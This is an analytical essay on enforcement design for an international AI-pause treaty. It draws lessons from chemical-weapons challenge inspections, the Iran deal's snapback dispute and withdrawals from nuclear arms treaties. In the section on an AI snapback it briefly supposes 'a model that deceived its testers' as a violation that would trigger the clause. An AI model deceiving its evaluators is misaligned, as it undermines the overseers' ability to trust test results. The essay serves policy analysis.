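*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of the treaty, avoids the veto. It is on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by two of MIRI's leaders. Its council has 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected countries. A majority can order an inspection, so an accused member would need allies to block one. But in both versions the accused government must approve the inspectors. The organisation is supposed to keep lists of acceptable inspectors, which would help only if a government could not remove names after an accusation.

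### Inspection unless the council objects

The MIRI draft borrows challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverses its voting rule. Under Article IX of the convention, any member can demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and it goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes within 12 hours to stop it. Stopping it requires three-quarters of all 41 council members, or at least 31, to consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

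The inspectors can arrive 12 hours after the accused government hears of the request. That government must give them access within the requested site, but it may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons and may propose other ways to show that it is complying. Afterwards the council considers whether there was a violation and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. An accuser that abused this right may have to pay some of the cost.

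This rule would not work on a council of two, because excluding the accuser and the accused would leave nobody to vote. Drafters could enlarge the council or give each side a fixed number of inspections that need no approval. The New START nuclear treaty took the second approach, allowing up to 18 inspections a year at declared sites. The MIRI draft already caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in each country, so drafters could let some of those go ahead without approval.

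A right to inspect is useful only if governments use it. The chemical weapons treaty entered into force in 1997, and as of 2025 no member had requested a challenge inspection. A state that requests one has to reveal some of its intelligence, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim to have been cleared. After a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites within a week. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead, and questions their choice of one target. A state with a strong enough military may prefer to act on its own evidence, and the MIRI draft would make that lawful.

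### Dates, findings and the Iran deal

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal also shows what can happen when an agreement makes punishment automatic. The deal gave Iran relief from sanctions in return for limits on its nuclear programme. The other parties were the United States, the European Union, China, France, Germany, Russia and Britain.

UN limits on arms sales to Iran were to last five years and limits on missile technology eight, or end sooner if the IAEA concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use. The IAEA never reached that conclusion, so the limits expired on schedule in 2020 and 2023.

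An AI pause that lasted for "five years or until a finding of safety, whichever comes first" would end after five years even if every expert thought that AI was still dangerous. With "whichever comes last", the pause would last at least five years and continue until the experts were satisfied, which might never happen. The choice of wording decides who bears the risk that the experts reach no conclusion, though negotiators could easily treat it as a detail.

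The penalty for violations also had to last as long as the limits it enforced. Iran's limits on enriched uranium were to last fifteen years, until early 2031, but the Security Council resolution that allowed sanctions to return automatically was to end in October 2025. The limits would have been without their main penalty for the last five years.

### How snapback worked

Normally, the Security Council can impose sanctions only if at least nine of its 15 members vote for them and none of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) votes against. Had Iran broken the deal, Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions. The negotiators therefore made the vote about keeping sanctions off. The procedure is in the text of resolution 2231, which appears in full in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive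 Agreement* (2015):

- A party to the deal notifies the council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by another.
- Within 30 days, the council votes on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If no member has proposed one within ten days, the council's president must.
- If the resolution fails, the old sanctions return at midnight Greenwich time after the thirtieth day.
- If the party that complained reports that the problem has been solved, the process stops.

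Russia or China could have vetoed a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, but that would have brought them back. To pass the resolution, Iran's supporters needed nine votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members, including the United States, Britain and France.

The accuser only had to believe that there had been a serious breach, not prove it, and the council only had to take into account the views of the states involved and of an advisory board. This made the threat credible, but it gave any one party great power over the deal. Iran declared in advance that it would treat the return of sanctions as a reason to stop complying.

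There was also a dispute over who counted as a party. The United States left the deal in 2018 but tried to use snapback in 2020, arguing that the resolution still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the council's 15 members disagreed, and the council took no action. A similar clause in an AI agreement should specify whether a state loses the right to complain once it leaves or stops complying.

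### The dispute of 2025

The deal allowed Iran 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.67%. By 2025, Iran was far over the limits. The IAEA put its stock at 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60%, a short step from weapons grade, according to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026). Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that June, and IAEA inspectors have been unable to check its enriched uranium since.

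On 28 August, Britain, France and Germany notified the Security Council and started the 30-day period. They had to do this by mid-September for the period to end before the resolution expired on 18 October. They offered to extend the resolution if Iran resumed cooperation with the IAEA, addressed concerns about its uranium and returned to serious negotiations.

Iran denied that it had broken the deal. Russia called the three European countries "chronic violators" of it, and China blamed the United States for leaving in 2018 and depriving Iran of the promised trade, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. Britain replied that the resolution required only a notification.

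A more technical objection, reported by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025), was that the Europeans had skipped the deal's own procedure for resolving disagreements, which took up to 35 days. The resolution supports the Europeans, since it only "encourages" the parties to use the deal's procedures first. But under the deal itself, a notification should describe good-faith efforts to exhaust them. The Europeans had invoked the procedure in January 2020 without settling anything, and the two sides could disagree about whether that attempt still counted five years later. A clause ending the procedure after 35 days, with or without a result, would have prevented this argument.

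On 19 September, four council members (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia) voted to continue the sanctions relief, nine voted against and two abstained. A week later, China and Russia proposed extending the whole deal by six months, until 18 April 2026, to leave time for diplomacy. Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails* (2025) reported that the proposal also won only four votes. The sanctions were due to return at 8 p.m. New York time the next day, 27 September.

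Governments disagree about whether the sanctions then returned. Britain, France, Germany and the United States hold that six earlier resolutions are back in force. China, Russia and Iran hold that the notification was invalid and that all the sanctions ended for good on 18 October 2025, when the resolution was due to expire. Under its own terms, the resolution does not expire in the usual way if the sanctions have already returned. This does not settle the dispute, because the sanctions never returned if the notification was invalid.

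### Sanctions without a committee

The restored sanctions freeze Iranian assets abroad, ban arms deals with Iran and penalise work on its missiles. They depend on a Security Council committee that oversees them and a panel of experts that investigates violations. These bodies are harder to restore than the sanctions themselves, because both needed the cooperation of governments that deny either body exists.

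As a result, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026), the committee had held no meetings by June 2026 and had approved none of the eight people a UN official had proposed for the expert panel. The committee agrees on its reports by consensus, so China and Russia could block each one. It did let through 13 requests for exemptions from the asset freeze, but each time China and Russia wrote to say that they did not recognise the committee.

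The council's members usually agree on the leaders of all its committees together, but the dispute over Iran also stopped them from doing so for 2026. The elected members called it the longest such delay in the council's history, as quoted in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026).

On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed a resolution to extend the Iran sanctions expert panel's mandate by a year, although 11 members voted for it. The mandate was due to end nine days later, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). France said it would study other ways to enforce the sanctions. One option is a monitoring team outside the council, like the one several countries set up after a Russian veto ended the UN's monitoring of North Korea in 2024.

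| Decision | What it takes | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Impose new sanctions | Nine votes and no veto | Any permanent member |
| Bring back the old ones by snapback | A notification and 30 days | Only nine votes and no veto for continued relief |
| Appoint experts or approve a committee report | No objection in the committee | Any council member |
| Renew the experts' mandate | Nine votes and no veto | Any permanent member |

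As its designers intended, snapback prevented Russia and China from using their vetoes to keep the sanctions off, and it gave governments that wanted to apply them a legal basis for doing so. But it changed the default only for the sanctions. The committee and the panel came back under their old rules, so Russia and China could block them. The designers might have kept the panel working by renewing its mandate automatically and letting the UN Secretary-General appoint its members.

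Russia and China regard the restored sanctions as illegal, and better drafting could not have made either country apply them. VOA, the US government's broadcaster, published an American accusation that Russia supplied Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026, in breach of one of the restored resolutions. The sanctions also did not get inspectors back to the uranium. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, and by September there was still no agreement on its nuclear programme.

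### A snapback for AI

Snapback would fit most naturally into an AI agreement after the parties have begun to relax the pause. Suppose they raise the training limit from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP. Either government could then report a serious problem, such as a hidden data centre or a model that deceived its testers, and the old limit would return 30 days later unless both governments voted to keep the new one.

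If either government could restore the limit whenever it believed the other had violated the agreement, both might be more willing to relax the limit, since neither would need the other's permission to go back. But this would also give a government that is behind an easy way to hold back its rival. If only the accuser's belief counts, either side can end a relaxation whenever it regrets it. Drafters could require an inspector to confirm a specific fact first, such as the existence of an undeclared cluster of chips, and let the accuser judge how serious it is.

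Drafters would also need a rule for models that developers trained lawfully under the higher limit. Resolution 2231 protected contracts that companies had signed with Iran before the sanctions returned, as long as the contracts had complied with the earlier rules. If an AI agreement gave models the same protection, developers would have a reason to start large runs as soon as they heard of a complaint. A better rule might protect only models finished before the complaint.

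The sanctions on Iran could work without Russia and China because other countries control a lot of trade and banking. But a training limit between two countries does not work if one of them ignores it. If Beijing denied that the old limit was back in force, as it did with the sanctions, Washington would have to either comply alone or end the pause.

### Leaving because of "extraordinary events"

A government that expects to lose a dispute may prefer to leave the agreement. The MIRI draft uses the extraordinary-events clause from the Cold War arms treaties, which lets the departing state decide whether its own reasons justify withdrawal. Three withdrawals show how governments have used this freedom.

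North Korea joined the NPT, the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, in 1985. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection because it suspected that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it had declared. The next month, North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty. The treaty requires three months' notice, and after talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it again announced that it was leaving, and claimed that it needed to wait only one more day because the other 89 had passed in 1993. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

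The treaty did not specify whether a suspended notice starts again from the beginning. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. This made little difference to North Korea's weapons programme. The Security Council imposed sanctions after the test, which shows that a country can still be punished after leaving a treaty, but the sanctions did not stop the programme either.

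The American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty was much more orderly. The treaty, signed in 1972, restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. In December 2001, President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice. The extraordinary events he cited were the threat of missile attacks by terrorists and hostile smaller states, which the treaty prevented the United States from defending against. He did not accuse Russia of cheating. President Putin called the decision a mistake, but Russia did not contest the right to leave, and the treaty ended in June 2002. The equivalent in an AI pause would be a government leaving because of a third country, the case Finke's withdrawal clause is mainly meant for.

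The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in 1987, banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It ended in a dispute over compliance. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that could fly further than 500 kilometres. Russia denied it and accused the United States of violating the treaty too, including by placing launchers in Romania that could fire banned missiles. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's launch tube and gave the range as 480 kilometres. American officials replied that nobody can judge a missile's range by looking at its launch tube.

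Inspectors might have helped, but the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, thirteen years after it entered into force, although the treaty had no end date. The negotiators had needed inspectors to watch the destruction of existing missiles and seem not to have planned for new missiles. As in the dispute over 150-kiloton nuclear tests, the two governments had agreed on a numerical limit but had no shared way to measure compliance with it.

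On 2 February 2019, the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal and immediately suspended its obligations, saying that Russia was in material breach. Russia suspended its own obligations the same day. The notice period had little effect because neither government considered itself bound during it. The treaty ended on 2 August, and on 18 August the United States tested a land-based cruise missile that flew more than 500 kilometres.

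### Four months' notice or twelve

A notice period gives the other parties time to persuade the departing government to stay or to prepare for its departure. The NPT and the chemical weapons treaty require about three months' notice, and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty requires a year. Finke proposes four months for an AI agreement, and the MIRI draft requires twelve.

Finke is concerned about an outsider catching up, and the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months. Construction time depends on the size of the data centre, and the fastest planned construction of one that uses a gigawatt of power takes 12 months, which would allow a longer notice period. Finke also warns that construction may speed up, and notes that monitoring might reveal an outsider's plans earlier.

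The MIRI draft focuses more on members that withdraw. Before the twelve-month withdrawal period ends, a departing country must hand over its advanced chip-making equipment and large clusters of AI chips, or make them permanently unusable. If it later tries to build superintelligence, the remaining members may take protective action. The drafters write that they could not readily find earlier treaties with withdrawal clauses that went as far.

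Given that aim, four months would be too short. The draft gives members 120 days at the start of the agreement just to list their chips and gather them in declared buildings. Removing or destroying all the chips under foreign supervision would presumably take longer.

The two proposals also differ in what a government can do on the day it leaves. Under Finke's terms, a country with a million H100s could keep them all and finish a run of 10^27 FLOP within about a month. The other parties would be safest if they gave notice as soon as that country did, so that they could all leave at about the same time. If they waited to see whether it really left, they would be four months behind. The agreement could prevent this by letting any party leave on the same date as the first.

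Under the MIRI terms, a country that withdraws has no large clusters to train on, so other countries have less reason to race it. The weakness is that the withdrawing country must cooperate in its own disarmament. A government that leaves lawfully loses its AI industry, while one that expels the inspectors keeps its chips but risks an attack. A nuclear power might well think that the others would not dare to attack, and the rule that it must surrender its chips would then make breaking the agreement more attractive than leaving it lawfully. The rule could also discourage governments from signing.

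The draft's authors acknowledge that this is hard in practice, and mention several ways to depend less on cooperation:

- Both governments install switches that let each of them permanently shut down the other's chips.
- New chips need regular approval from several countries to keep working.
- Important data centres stand in third countries, which could seize or destroy them.

The draft requires none of these, and each has its own danger. A government that could switch off its rival's chips might do so in a dispute over something else, such as Taiwan. An advantage of the approval system is that chips can be turned back on after a mistake.

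The withdrawal article also does not specify whether the United States or China would keep its council vote after giving notice. If China kept its vote, it could veto every storage site proposed for its chips. The agreement would then require China to make the chips permanently inoperable, but the council could not declare China in breach without China's consent.

### The limit while a dispute is open

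A dispute about an AI agreement could last for months, and somebody has to decide what developers may do in the meantime. The accused country's training run, the accuser's own obligations, and the limit itself can each continue or stop.

Stopping the run is the easiest response to defend. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training and can restart from the latest one, so an innocent developer loses time but little work. The MIRI draft requires a government that discovers an illegal run in its own territory to halt it until the technical body allows it to continue, but it has no such rule for a run that one government calls illegal and the other calls lawful. *If Anyone Builds It* includes a stricter principle for declared data centres, under which chips must be switched off if inspectors cannot get enough assurance about what the chips are doing. Applied to disputes, this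 principle would require the accused to stop the run whenever inspectors could not get enough assurance that it was lawful.

That cost is small in money. If an H100 rents for two dollars an hour, leaving 10,000 of them idle for 30 days costs about $14 million. Making an unsuccessful accuser pay would compensate the developer but do little to discourage a government that wanted to delay a rival. Twelve complaints a year, each stopping the chips for 30 days, would keep a data centre idle for almost the whole year, and the MIRI draft allows 20 inspections. The agreement could require new evidence before a second halt at a site that inspectors had already cleared. For the inspection itself, it seems right to charge only for abusive requests, as the chemical weapons treaty does, because governments should not be afraid to report an honest suspicion.

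A party that accuses another of a violation should remain bound by the agreement while the accusation is investigated. In the INF dispute, the United States and Russia both stopped complying months before the treaty ended, and the law on material breach gave the United States an argument for doing so. Drafters could prohibit this by allowing a party to suspend its obligations only after inspectors have reported a violation or the accused has refused them access for, say, ten days. A government that was certain its rival was cheating might not wait, but it would then be openly breaking the agreement.

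If the dispute is about whether the pause should end, the limit has to stay in place until somebody rules, since nobody can undo a training run that proves premature. Delay hurts the state that wants to resume, so its rival has a reason to prolong the dispute. A deadline for the ruling would help, provided that neither state can gain from its own delays. If a council has 90 days to decide and the state opposing resumption takes 40 days to let its experts attend a joint test, the council could still decide on day 90 without them. If instead the state that wants to resume withholds its model for 40 days, the deadline would move to day 130.
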